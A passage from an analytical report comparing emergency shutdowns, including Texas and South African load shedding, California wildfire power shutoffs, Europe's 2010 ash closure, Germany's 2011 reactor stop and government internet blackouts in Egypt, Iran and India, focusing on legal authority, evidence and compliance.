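None of the companies had planned for cuts of this size or length. ERCOT had also dropped its load-shedding drills for the winter of 2020 because of the pandemic. A drill might have shown how quickly the spare circuits would run out, but it could not have created more. To free up more circuits, FERC and NERC recommended remote switches that divide a circuit into smaller pieces, so that a utility can keep a hospital supplied and still cut power to others in the neighbourhood. They also suggested using smart meters to find large users that could be disconnected with little harm, such as a factory that had closed because of the cold.

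The Texas order does well on three parts of the four-part test, because ERCOT gave it, the utilities obeyed it, and the legislature left the authority to order cuts in place. The remaining part, whether the cuts lasted as long as intended, is harder to judge. ERCOT kept the overall cuts in force only while electricity was short, as intended, but individual households that were supposed to take short turns without electricity went without it for days.

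### Cutting power to the gas supply

Texas generates much of its electricity from natural gas, and many of the wells and plants that produce the gas run on electricity. When utilities cut power to a gas facility, less fuel reaches the power stations, which may force the grid operator to order more cuts.

Most of the gas production and processing sites the inquiry surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. A gas company had to notify its utility to get on a list, and one relevant form excluded "field services", a category that usually covers gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in ERCOT's programme for customers who agree to disconnect in an emergency.

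ERCOT did not foresee the problem because it only set how much power to cut. The utilities knew their circuits, but not necessarily which pump or compressor supplied which power station. The gas companies knew that, but many had not told anyone. Engineers had seen the risk ten years earlier, when the report on the 2011 freeze recommended that utilities review which gas facilities needed protection.

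It is unclear how much of the fall in gas production was caused by load shedding. FERC attributed 21.5 percent of the fall to loss of power and 43.3 percent to freezing and other weather. The 21.5 percent includes sites where ice had brought down the power lines, which investigators could not separate from sites that utilities had switched off. Sixty percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already failed or cut their output by 14 February, before ERCOT ordered any firm load off. Load shedding therefore worsened a gas shortage that had already begun and, contrary to a common claim, did not cause it.

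Senate Bill 3, a Texas law of June 2021, required state agencies and ERCOT to map the electricity supply chain and designate critical gas facilities. A facility qualifies only if it has prepared to operate in severe weather, so a company cannot get protection from power cuts for a well that would freeze anyway. The inquiry warned against protecting too many sites, because each exempt circuit lengthens outages for everyone else.

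The law also required utilities to inform their customers about involuntary cuts. A later law extended emergency disconnection to large new data centres, and the state's supreme court held ERCOT immune from lawsuits. The power to cut customers off survived, but ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive within weeks and all three utility commissioners resigned, even though federal investigators approved of the control room's actions.

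### South Africa's numbered stages

In South Africa the shortage lasted for years, and the authorities shed load on a timetable. Eskom, the state-owned utility, generates most of the country's electricity. When its ageing coal-fired stations could not meet demand, it announced a numbered stage of cuts. Each stage added roughly 1,000 megawatts, so stage 4 meant cutting about 4,000.

Eskom and the municipalities that distribute electricity divided the country into blocks and published when each block would lose power at each stage. On a common version of the schedule, stage 1 meant up to three two-hour cuts in four days. Stage 4 meant up to twelve, and stage 6 up to eighteen, or about nine hours a day. People looked up their block on a website or phone app and planned cooking, work and school around the cuts.

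The timetable limited what local officials could decide. Eskom still chose the stage, often at short notice, but anyone could then check which areas were due to lose power and whether they had lost it. Texas could not have given this warning on the first night, when control room operators had only minutes to act. By the second day, a Texas utility could have told people how long they were likely to wait for power, if it had still had circuits to rotate.

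South African rules allowed utilities to spare essential services, but only where they could physically do so. A hospital on its own line could stay connected, but one that shared a line with a suburb often lost grid power along with it and ran on generators. Large mines and factories generally cut their consumption by a set share when instructed and kept the rest of their supply. This made technical sense because a sudden loss of power can damage a furnace or trap miners underground. It also meant that a smelter could keep running while the houses around it had no electricity.

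In 2023 the High Court in Pretoria ordered the government to take reasonable steps to protect public hospitals, schools and police stations from the cuts, and the government appealed. The court did not take away Eskom's power to shed load, and could hardly have done so without risking the grid, because there was not enough electricity to meet demand.

That year was the worst, with Eskom cutting customers off on more than 300 days by most counts, at stages up to 6. Households and businesses that could afford solar panels, batteries or generators bought them, so the cuts came to affect the rich much less than the poor, even though the timetable treated every block alike.

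In the May 2024 general election, the African National Congress (ANC) fell from 57.5 percent of the vote to about 40 percent and lost its majority for the first time since the end of apartheid. Load shedding very likely contributed, but nobody can say by how much. Voters were also angry about unemployment, crime and corruption, and a new party led by the former president Jacob Zuma took about 15 percent. The cuts had stopped two months before the vote, but any support this won the ANC came too late or was too small to save its majority.

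Load shedding returned in early 2025, then stopped again. Eskom has counted its days without cuts since 16 May 2025. In the financial year that began that April, it cut supply for only 26 hours over four days in April and May, according to SAnews' *Eskom continues progress under Generation Recovery Plan* (2026). SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) reported that the count had passed 560 days by 30 November 2026. Over the financial year to that date, Eskom's power stations had been available to produce 68 percent of their potential output, the highest figure in six years. SAnews is the government's news agency and the figures are Eskom's own, but a return of national cuts would be hard to hide. Routine load shedding ended because the power stations performed better, without a legislature or court having to withdraw the authority to impose it.

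Eskom still makes another kind of cut, called load reduction. It switches off particular areas at busy times to protect overloaded local equipment, even when the country has enough power. Eskom blames illegal connections and tampered meters, and the areas affected are often poor. According to a November statement in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), the reach of load reduction had shrunk by 94 percent. The customers still affected lack a reliable supply even though load shedding has ended, and they have no assurance that everyone else is taking a turn.

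### Speed, favouritism and consent

Written rules made the Texas cuts fast. ERCOT ordered 10,500 megawatts off in forty minutes and did not have to persuade any company to accept its share. Its alert levels tied each step to a number on the operators' screens, which made danger harder to miss. This mattered because formal authority alone was not enough. FirstEnergy could also have disconnected customers in 2003, but it did not recognise the danger.

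Rules can also reduce suspicion of favouritism if people can see them being followed. A South African household that lost power could check the timetable and see that another block was next. Texans without heat could see lit windows nearby but had no easy way to tell whether the utility was protecting a hospital or favouring someone. FERC and NERC suggested that utilities share some information about protected circuits for this reason. The benefit is plausible but unproven, since there is no measurement from either country of how much a timetable changed people's suspicions.

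Equal cuts don't ensure fairness, because a fixed share for each company, or two hours for each block, ignores who lives on each circuit. Two hours without power inconveniences a family with a battery but can endanger someone who depends on an oxygen machine. Texas had categories for customers with serious medical conditions, but a register is of limited use when a whole circuit goes off for days. Sparing more people would also have lengthened the outages for everyone else, so choosing whom to exempt was a political decision even when engineers made it.

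Public consent is even harder to secure in advance. Customers in Texas had never agreed to go without heat for three days, and the plans available to them described much milder cuts. South Africans knew exactly what each stage involved, which made the cuts easier to live with but did not persuade them that the cuts were acceptable. They could see that the shortage came from years of failing power stations, and a timetable gave them no say over that, even if it was applied evenly.

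## Shutting down before the harm: wildfire power cuts, volcanic ash and German reactors

When Texas cut power to customers in February 2021, grid operators could watch the frequency fall and then recover. Officials who shut a system down as a precaution have no such measurement to show that the shutdown was needed or that it worked. The public sees the dark houses, stranded passengers or idle power stations, but not the fire or crash that the shutdown prevented.

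Suppose that, on average, one dangerous windstorm in ten would make a power line start a deadly fire. A utility that switches off its lines before every storm prevents the fire, but nine shutoffs in ten achieve nothing, and nobody can tell afterwards which one mattered. Leaving the lines on would look like the right decision after nine storms in ten. The shutoffs may still be sound policy, and a break-even test can calculate how likely the harm would have to be to justify the disruption. But customers experience the shutoffs one at a time, and after several they have some reason to think the utility is too cautious.

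California's electricity companies, Europe's aviation authorities and the German government all had to justify shutdowns in this position.

### Why California's utilities switch off power lines

In a public safety power shutoff, a utility switches off power lines in advance because weather could make them start a wildfire. Unlike rotating outages, these shutoffs happen when there is plenty of electricity. Power lines start fewer than a tenth of California's wildfires but about half of its most destructive ones, because the dry wind that breaks a line also spreads the flames.

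The utilities decide for themselves when to switch off the power. The largest, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), supplies most of northern and central California. According to PG&E's guide, its models use hourly data on wind, humidity, temperature and the moisture in living and dead vegetation to estimate the danger of a fire starting and spreading. The company generally becomes concerned when humidity falls below 30 percent and sustained winds exceed about 20 miles an hour. Its forecasters also look at canyons and ridges, where gusts can be much stronger than nearby, according to CBS News.

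SFBay reported that in 2021 PG&E also began to consider the risk of trees falling on its lines when deciding whether to cut power, as a federal judge supervising the company's criminal probation had recommended.

In 2008, a year after its lines had started several large fires, San Diego Gas & Electric asked its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to approve such shutoffs. The commission refused in 2009 because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs and dangers to customers. In 2012 it accepted that a utility's existing duty to run a safe system gave it the authority to cut power, provided that regulators could review each shutoff afterwards. The commission extended the rules to the other large private utilities in 2018.

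By then the companies had a strong financial reason to use them. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, a Californian whose house burns down because of a utility's equipment can claim compensation without proving that the utility was careless. In 2017 the CPUC also refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million of its 2007 fire costs from customers.

A year later a PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E had warned customers in the area that it might switch off their power, then decided the weather did not justify it. Even if PG&E had gone ahead, its rules at the time would have excluded the high-voltage line that started the fire. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims it estimated at more than $30 billion. The CPUC later imposed what one commissioner, quoted by YubaNet, called a "record penalty" over the fires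 of 2017 and 2018.

A shutoff exposes a utility to much smaller claims than a fire does. In 2023 the California Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit seeking $2.5 billion for customers' losses in the 2019 shutoffs, because such claims would interfere with the CPUC's supervision. A utility that weighs only its own liabilities will therefore switch off power too readily. That does not show that any particular shutoff was excessive, since the old practice of leaving lines on had led to fatal fires.

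### October 2019 and the penalties that followed

On 9 October 2019 PG&E began cutting power to about 730,000 customer accounts, and on 26 October it began a second shutoff that reached more than 940,000. Together the shutoffs affected millions of people. Insurance Journal reported that both lasted several days and reached dozens of counties.

PG&E's website crashed when customers most needed it, and its outage maps were inaccurate. According to CBS News, the company gave no warning to about 50,000 customers. It also failed to notify 1,100 customers in its Medical Baseline programme, which is for people who depend on electrical medical equipment.

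Restoring power was slow because crews had to inspect the lines for damage after the wind dropped. The CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019).

The power cuts also failed to prevent a fire. On 23 October PG&E switched off local lines in part of Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line running. State investigators traced the Kincade Fire, which started there that day and burned nearly 78,000 acres, to a failure on that line.

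An independent customer advocate's office within the CPUC asked for a fine of nearly $166 million. In May 2021 the CPUC announced a penalty of $106 million, minus $86 million for bill credits that PG&E's shareholders had already funded at the governor's direction. Of the remaining $20 million, about $12.2 million went to customers in the affected areas generally, $6.4 million to Medical Baseline customers and $1.4 million to a program that provides backup batteries.

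The penalty was for how PG&E had carried out the shutoffs, and the company kept its authority to order them. CPUC (2021) found that the state's three big private utilities had broken its guidelines in many of their 2019 shutoffs. In June 2021 the commission barred them from raising rates to recover revenue lost in future shutoffs until they could show that they were properly weighing the harm to customers. This moved a little of the cost of shutoffs onto the companies that ordered them.

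### Smaller shutoffs and the fires that did not start

PG&E's shutoffs fell from about two million in 2019 to about 650,000 in 2020, 80,000 in 2021 and none in 2022, counting an account each time it lost power. The company had installed switches that divide long lines into shorter sections, and its forecasts covered smaller areas. Both changes contributed to the fall, as did calmer weather.

Automatic outages also replaced some of the planned shutoffs. From 2021, PG&E set many lines to disconnect within a tenth of a second of a fault, such as a branch touching a wire. These settings caused more than 2,000 outages in 2022, when PG&E carried out no planned shutoffs, and customers got no warning.

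Planned shutoffs have continued. In June 2025 PG&E warned thousands of customers in 15 counties of shutoffs (ABC30, *PG&E begins Public Safety Power Shutoffs ahead of fire weather*, 2025). After another shutoff in July 2026, PG&E (2026) still called them a necessary last resort.

The best evidence that shutoffs prevent fires comes from the inspections afterwards. After a shutoff in August 2021, PG&E (2021) reported at least ten cases of damage or hazards on its lines, at least four of which could have started a fire if the power had been on. Most precautions produce less evidence than this, but it is still weak evidence that the shutoff averted a disaster, because a branch on a live wire does not always start a fire and most fires stay small. The count also comes from the company that ordered the shutoff.

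### Closing Europe's airspace in April 2010

Volcanic ash melts at about 1,100°C, well below the temperature inside a modern jet engine, and the molten ash can stick to the engine's parts. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Indonesia and glided down about 7,000 metres before its crew could restart them. A KLM jet had a similar failure over Alaska in 1989, and both planes landed safely. Afterwards the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, told pilots to avoid ash at any concentration.

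The rule caused little disruption while there was clear air to fly through. On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to erupt more violently, and steady winds carried the ash across northern Europe. At times the ash covered so much of the continent that aircraft could not take off or land without crossing it, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Volcanic Ash* (2010).

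No European body had the power to close the continent's airspace. The European Commission's *Air travel* (2010), a statement by the EU's transport commissioner on 15 April, described such closures as a duty of national authorities. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent, could not overrule them. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS announced that from noon that day it would not clear aircraft to fly on instruments in contaminated airspace. This grounded airliners, which need that clearance. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the safety regulator, backed the decision with a notice to pilots. FlightGlobal reported that authorities in more than 20 countries closed their airspace, which in effect shut some 300 airports.

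They had maps of the cloud but knew little about how thick it was. The charts marked its edge at 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air and gave no concentrations inside that line, as Alexander (2013), in *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation*, points out. Aircraft therefore had to stay out of thin haze as well as dense ash. His chronology, based on Eurocontrol's data, gives the daily traffic:

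| April 2010 | Flights in Europe | Fall, in percent | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | 28,087 | None | The eruption intensifies |
| Thursday 15 | 20,842 | 27.1 | NATS stops giving clearances |
| Friday 16 | 11,659 | 59.2 | Germany closes its airspace |
| Saturday 17 | 5,335 | 76.5 | Attempts to reopen some areas fail |
| Sunday 18 | 5,204 | 79.2 | Some countries open airspace above 6,000 metres |
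| Monday 19 | 9,330 | 66.8 | Ministers agree on new zones |
| Tuesday 20 | 13,101 | 52.4 | Britain reopens in the evening |
| Wednesday 21 | 21,916 | 22.0 | Most remaining airspace opens |
| Thursday 22 | 27,284 | 4.5 | Traffic is close to normal |

In all, airlines cancelled about 108,000 flights, disrupting the plans of 10.5 million passengers. *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), by the airlines' trade association IATA, estimated lost revenue at $1.7 billion, with losses of around $400 million a day at the peak. These figures are for lost sales, not lost profit. Airlines saved on fuel and some passengers rebooked, but the companies also had to pay for stranded passengers' hotels and meals. Ryanair objected to paying for a disruption it had not caused, and lost at the European Court of Justice in 2013.

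The closure also created dangers. Alexander mentions life-threatening delays in delivering bone marrow from donors in North America to patients in Europe.

### How a numerical limit reopened the sky

The CAA could not simply relax the zero-tolerance rule, because nobody had established how much ash an engine could safely take. The CAA (2016) later released a May 2010 briefing that describes the rule as "not based on hard scientific evidence". From 16 April the regulator brought together almost 100 organisations by telephone to look for a safe limit. Research aircraft measured the cloud, and engineers examined engines before and after test flights.

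Airlines made test flights too, partly to pressure governments. Lufthansa and KLM flew aircraft without passengers on 17 April and reported no damage. British Airways flew a jumbo jet behind a research aircraft. Alexander calls that flight "largely" a provocation and places it around 20 April, but the CAA dates it to 18 April. The CAA's date is more likely to be right because the regulator took part in the tests and drew up its chronology within a month.

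On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to replace the single ban with three zones: a no-fly zone for the densest ash, an area where aircraft could fly with extra precautions, and unrestricted airspace. The engine manufacturers had not yet agreed to flights through any ash, but the following afternoon they accepted a limit of 2 milligrams per cubic metre. The CAA's board met 45 minutes later and adopted the limit, and British airspace reopened at 10 p.m. Three of the first flights into Heathrow reported a smell of sulphur, a sign that they had flown through or near ash.

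The limit doubled to 4 milligrams in May for aircraft whose manufacturers agreed. Theresa Villiers, the aviation minister, told MPs that the permitted concentration had risen twentyfold since the start of the crisis, as Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010) records. She did not promise to compensate the airlines, and said the starting presumption was that businesses should bear their own operating risks.

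### Whether evidence or cost changed the rule

On 21 April, the chief executive of the CAA denied that airlines had pushed the regulator into its decision and attributed the decision to the data. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers, however, wrote that the closure caused enough economic difficulty that manufacturers "were pressed to define specific limits".

Both accounts are partly right. The cost of the closure explains why anyone looked for an ash limit that week. Engineers had known about the hazard for decades, but research had focused on flights through the dense plume near a volcano because airlines could avoid the thin ash farther away. SASIG (2010), a group of local authorities with an interest in aviation, reports that Lord Adonis, transport secretary during the closure, told MPs that nobody had done any contingency planning.

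Cost explains the timing less well. Losses were close to their peak on Sunday 18 April and the airlines were publicly demanding to fly, yet British airspace stayed closed until the manufacturers agreed two days later. The evidence gave the manufacturers a basis for agreeing, and would have given regulators a defence if an aircraft had got into trouble the following week.

The manufacturers were in much the same position as a Californian utility. They could share the blame for a crash if they named too high a limit, while airlines and passengers bore the losses from the closure. Villiers described part of the task as separating manufacturers' concerns about safety from those about the commercial effects of engine damage.

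A few days of test flights could not prove that 2 milligrams per cubic metre was the right limit. Alexander considers the limits arbitrary and notes that very serious engine damage seems to begin at around 2 grams, a thousand times higher. That suggests a wide margin against sudden engine failure, though thinner ash can still wear engines down over many flights. The international pilots' federation IFALPA thought zero tolerance was probably unrealistic but wanted limits based on scientifically validated measurements.

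Later research did not settle whether the original closure was necessary. A study by scientists in Copenhagen and Iceland found that the ash had been a serious hazard to aircraft, which EarthSky took as vindication of the officials. The German Aerospace Center, whose research aircraft had flown through the cloud, reported that the ash over Germany never exceeded the new limit (DLR's *Ten megatons of ash and three megatons of sulphur dioxide* (2011)). Both findings can be true, because ash particles can be sharp and melt easily but be too thinly spread to stop an engine. The German result shows that the new rule would have kept more airspace open, but not that the rule was safe.

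When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines cancelled about 900 of 90,000 flights, according to the CAA. By then, airlines could apply to fly through ash that would have grounded them a year earlier. However, the two eruptions are not directly comparable, because Grímsvötn disrupted flights for only a few days.

### Germany's three-month reactor stop

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Months earlier, the German parliament had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that she was suspending the extension for three months. The next day she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut down the seven oldest reactors for the same period while experts reviewed the safety of all 17.

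German states supervise reactors on behalf of the federal government, so the formal orders had to come from state ministries. On 18 March the environment ministry of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to close both reactors at Biblis. Reactor A shut down that day, and B was already off for maintenance.

The government's first statements left its legal basis unclear. The Bundestag's research service noted that the government could have meant either to suspend the law extending the reactors' lives or to use its supervisory powers. A government cannot suspend a law that parliament has passed, so it could rely only on its supervisory powers. Section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act allows the authorities to stop a reactor temporarily if it breaches the law or its licence, or if its condition could endanger people or property through radiation.

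That clause is about the condition of a particular plant, and the tsunami had changed nothing at Biblis. The government argued that Fukushima had exposed risks that earlier safety assessments had dismissed, and that a suspicion of danger was enough for a temporary stop. But somebody still had to assess whether the suspicion applied to each reactor. The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, concluded in 2011 that nobody had done this for any of the seven and that the orders were probably unlawful. Hesse's officials also had doubts. A later inquiry report by the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament, has a heading on why events in Japan did not apply directly to Biblis.

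Critics suspected that the government was influenced by the election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, which Merkel's party lost after almost 58 years in power there. Public alarm and the election probably affected how quickly the government acted, but the courts did not need to determine its motive.

### Obeyed in a day, unlawful two years later

RWE sued on 1 April 2011. In German law, a lawsuit normally suspends an administrative order until the court decides, unless the authority has demanded immediate enforcement. Hesse had not, so RWE could have tried to restart Biblis A within weeks. It chose to keep the reactor shut at least as much because of politics as because of the order. A restart would have been deeply unpopular, and the authorities could have responded with a stronger order.

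In February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled that the closure was illegal because the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing or shown that the conditions in section 19 applied (World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*). Germany's highest administrative court dismissed the state's appeals in a decision made public in January 2014 (Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*).

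The judgment came too late to restart any reactors. In the summer of 2011, parliament had already withdrawn permission to operate from the seven reactors and an eighth that had been out of service, and had set closing dates for the rest. The Constitutional Court largely upheld that law but found that parts of it violated the companies' property rights (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar*, 2016). The government eventually agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out.

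The companies had less success in claiming damages for the three-month stop. The Bundestag's researchers had warned in 2011 that a company would have to challenge the order before it could claim damages. E.ON and EnBW, which ran other reactors on the list, had not challenged it. They later sought about €380 million and €260 million, but courts in Hanover and Bonn rejected their claims in 2016 because a timely lawsuit could have prevented the loss. RWE had sued in time and sought €235 million, but the companies gave up their outstanding claims over the stop as part of a wider settlement on nuclear waste.

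On the four-part test, the German order succeeded at first but later failed. The operators obeyed the state's order and the reactors stayed off for the full three months, but the government's legal power was narrower than it had assumed. The same closures mostly survived once parliament had voted for them.

### Triggers, proof and end dates

| | California shutoffs | European ash closure | German reactor stop |
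|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Forecast of dangerous wind and dry vegetation | Forecast of any ash | An accident in another country |
| Who had to prove what | Utility must justify each shutoff afterwards | Those who wanted to fly had to show it was safe | State had to show danger at each reactor, but did not |
| Planned end | Wind drops and crews have checked the lines | None until the ash cleared | Three months |
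| Actual end | Usually within days | New limit after six days in Britain | None; parliament made it permanent |

The ash rule was the easiest to apply on the first day, because NATS had only to see ash on a chart, without having to show that an engine would fail. It was also the hardest to end, because it specified no measurement that would allow flights to resume, and the people who wanted one had to fly through the ash to get it.

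Germany's end date was a weaker safeguard than it looks, because nobody had said in March what a reactor would have to demonstrate by June to restart. In May the federal reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been, and parliament closed the oldest ones anyway. Parliament was entitled to judge that the remaining risk was too high. The three months gave it time to make that choice, though the order had described them as time for a safety review.

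California's rules have an advantage because shutoffs recur and utilities must report to the CPUC after each one. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report* (2026) reached the commission two weeks after a two-day shutoff that June. Regulators still cannot know which fires a shutoff prevented, but with enough reports they can compare forecast winds with actual winds and check how often crews found a damaged line.

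## Government internet blackouts

A government that orders an internet blackout, cutting all or most internet access in a country or region, often doesn't admit it, unlike a Californian utility after a power shutoff. The Wire (2026) reports that campaigners recorded 64 shutdowns linked to protests and political instability in 2025, and that governments publicly acknowledged only a third of them. Telecom carriers usually obey such orders anyway, so a government can cut off a country or region without public agreement.

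### What the global count includes

A campaign run by the digital rights group Access Now recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and the most since the count began in 2016 (*Rising and resisting in the darkness*, 2026). Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases.

Access Now collects reports of shutdowns from partners around the world and records those it can verify. It counts any deliberate disruption that makes the internet, or a communication service that runs on it, unusable for a particular population or place. The 2025 total therefore includes 94 blocks of individual platforms, such as Facebook and Telegram, as well as full blackouts. A local cut of a few hours can count the same as a national one of several months, so the total shows how often governments interfere but is a poor guide to how many people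 they cut off.

Access Now's count of shutdowns is also a minimum. *When repression meets resistance* (2026) describes signs of hundreds or even thousands of disruptions in Russia during 2025, which officials mostly justified as a defence against drones. The database listed only 17 of them because partners were still checking the rest. The number left out is far larger than the recorded worldwide rise of nine between 2024 and 2025, so the data are better evidence that shutdowns are widespread than that they are increasing.

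### How to disconnect a country

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver data to, and these announcements, called routes, spread around the world within minutes. If a carrier withdraws its routes, computers elsewhere can no longer send data to its customers. Egypt's carriers did this in 2011. The method is fast, but it also cuts off any ministry or bank that uses the same addresses.

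Alternatively, routers at a country's border can keep announcing the routes but discard the data when it arrives. Iran has moved to this method, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). During the 2019 blackout, the share of Iran's address blocks visible to the rest of the world fell from 85 percent to 55 percent. In the 2022 and 2026 blackouts, it stayed between 80 and 88 percent, even though most traffic had stopped. Because the routes still exist, the authorities can keep selected users or sites connected by putting them on a whitelist.

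*From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reconstructs how Iran's January blackout began, using traffic data from the monitoring company Kentik. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, the state carrier began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. Few Iranians would have noticed, since IPv6 carried less than 1 percent of the country's traffic. Traffic on the older system began to plunge at 16:30 and took more than two hours to fall to almost nothing, though about 98 percent of the older addresses were still visible from abroad.

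Shutting down mobile networks takes a separate step, because calls and texts within a country don't cross its border. The carriers have to switch off calls, data or individual masts, which also lets a government cut off a single district. Governments can also throttle a connection, slowing it until it is barely usable. Iran began throttling widely during the protests of 2009, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. A throttled connection is still on, so the government can more easily deny having cut it.

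Outsiders can also struggle to tell when a blackout has ended. After both of Iran's 2026 blackouts, worldwide scans seemed to find more than 3 million Iranian machines online, about 3.6 times as many as before January. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed a sample of the addresses, they found that most of the extra machines didn't exist. Equipment at Iran's gateway was sending fake replies, some from addresses that no machine can use.

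### Why carriers obey

A government can cut its country off from the internet with very few orders if only a few companies connect the country to the rest of the world. In 2012 James Cowie of Renesys, another monitoring company, counted the companies with direct foreign connections in each country. Sixty-one countries had one or two, while 32 had more than 40. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) explains that almost all of Iran's international traffic passes through two gateways. The state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company runs the larger one, and a research institute runs the other. The two can act separately, and universities briefly regained access through the institute on 9 January.

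Cowie rated India at low risk of a national disconnection because it had many foreign connections, but Indian authorities order more shutdowns than authorities in almost any other country. Most are local cuts to mobile data, which authorities can impose through the carriers' licences without controlling the country's foreign connections.

A telecom licence usually requires the holder to follow security orders. A carrier that refuses may lose the licence and its local staff may face arrest, and it can't move its masts and cables to another country. A carrier that obeys an order for a short blackout loses a few days' revenue and some of its reputation.

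A government may tolerate little delay from a company it orders to shut down a network. Iran's government could close the international gateway through its own company, but it needed Irancell, the country's second-largest mobile operator, to switch off the domestic mobile network. Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls on 8 January, according to Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026). Irancell's state-backed majority shareholders removed him for the delay and installed a military veteran without telling MTN, the South African company that owns the other 49 percent. A cybersecurity expert quoted in L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran the history of the great blackout* put the delay at 60 to 90 minutes.

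Satellite internet avoids both kinds of control. SpaceX's Starlink has worked in Iran for more than three years without a local licence. Norway and the United States share responsibility for Starlink's registration. A United Nations radio board urged Norway to have SpaceX disable its terminals in Iran, but the board cannot enforce its decisions. Iran has responded by jamming the signal and arresting people who set up terminals. Madory points out that smuggled equipment cannot restore service to 90 million people.

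### Egypt's five days offline

Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Just after midnight on the 28th, the main internet providers withdrew the routes that connected their networks to the rest of the internet, all within minutes of one another. One smaller provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The government also ordered mobile carriers to suspend service in selected areas. Mobile calls returned on the 29th and the internet on 2 February.

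Vodafone, one of the largest carriers, gave legal obligation as one of its two reasons for obeying. In its first statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011), the company said that the authorities had the right to issue the order under Egyptian law "and we are obliged to comply". It didn't name a clause, but the likely basis is Article 67 of the 2003 telecommunications law, which allows the authorities to take over any carrier's network and staff in a disaster, a general mobilisation or any other case concerning national security. The clause is so broad that a carrier would have had little chance of showing that an order fell outside it.

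Vodafone's second reason for complying was that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and service would then have taken much longer to restore, according to a company statement quoted in Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011). If so, refusing would have made the outage worse for customers. But the same argument would justify obeying almost any order from a government that controls the equipment. In *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business listed smaller steps that Vodafone could have considered, such as asking for written instructions and an explanation, and saw no sign that the company had taken any of them. Written instructions would have recorded who ordered the blackout, though they might not have stopped it.

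The authorities also made carriers send text messages to their customers. Zawya (2011) reported that Vodafone publicly protested about those messages and cited the law's emergency powers. So carriers could complain about an order while carrying it out.

The blackout did not end the protests. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour treated the sudden cut as a natural experiment and compared where people protested before and after it. Crowds had centred on Tahrir Square in Cairo, but on 28 January protests broke out in many more places. He argued that the cut alerted people who had ignored the unrest and led others to go outside to find out what was happening. But 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called for marches from mosques across the city after noon prayers, so the protests might have spread just as far with the internet on. His findings are good evidence that the blackout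 failed to suppress the protests, but weaker evidence that it made them grow.

Mubarak resigned on 11 February. In May an administrative court fined him, his prime minister and his interior minister a total of about $91 million for damaging the economy (Los Angeles Times, *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet*, 2011). According to Egypt Independent, the court also ruled that the blackout had violated freedom of expression and had not served national security.

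The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the fines in March 2018, and Enterprise's *Administrative Court overturns ruling against Mubarak, Nazif, Adly over 2011 telecom shutdown* (2018) noted that the decision was final. Egypt Independent reported that the court relied partly on an earlier criminal ruling and found that the cut had served the public interest and state security. The decision removed the only judgment against the use of the power to order a blackout. By then the government that had used this power was gone and a former army chief had been president for almost four years, but the power remained in place.

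### India's written rules

Until 2017, Indian officials mostly cut the internet under a general power that let local magistrates issue urgent orders to prevent danger or disorder. That year the central government issued rules specifically for internet shutdowns, which allowed them only in a public emergency or for public safety. New rules under the Telecommunications Act replaced these in November 2024.

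| | 2017 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may give the order | The home secretary of the central or state government; in unavoidable circumstances, a senior official they have authorised, if they confirm the order within 24 hours | The same |
| Written reasons | Required | Required, along with the area and duration |
| Publication | Not required by the rules | Required |
| Time limit | None at first; 15 days after a 2020 amendment | 15 days |
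| Review | A committee of senior officials, within five working days | A committee of senior officials, within five days |

Most of the changes follow from a Supreme Court case about Kashmir. In August 2019 the authorities cut phone and internet services there, just before the central government removed the region's constitutional autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of a Kashmiri newspaper, went to court because her staff could not publish. The government offered the judges samples of the suspension orders instead of producing them all.

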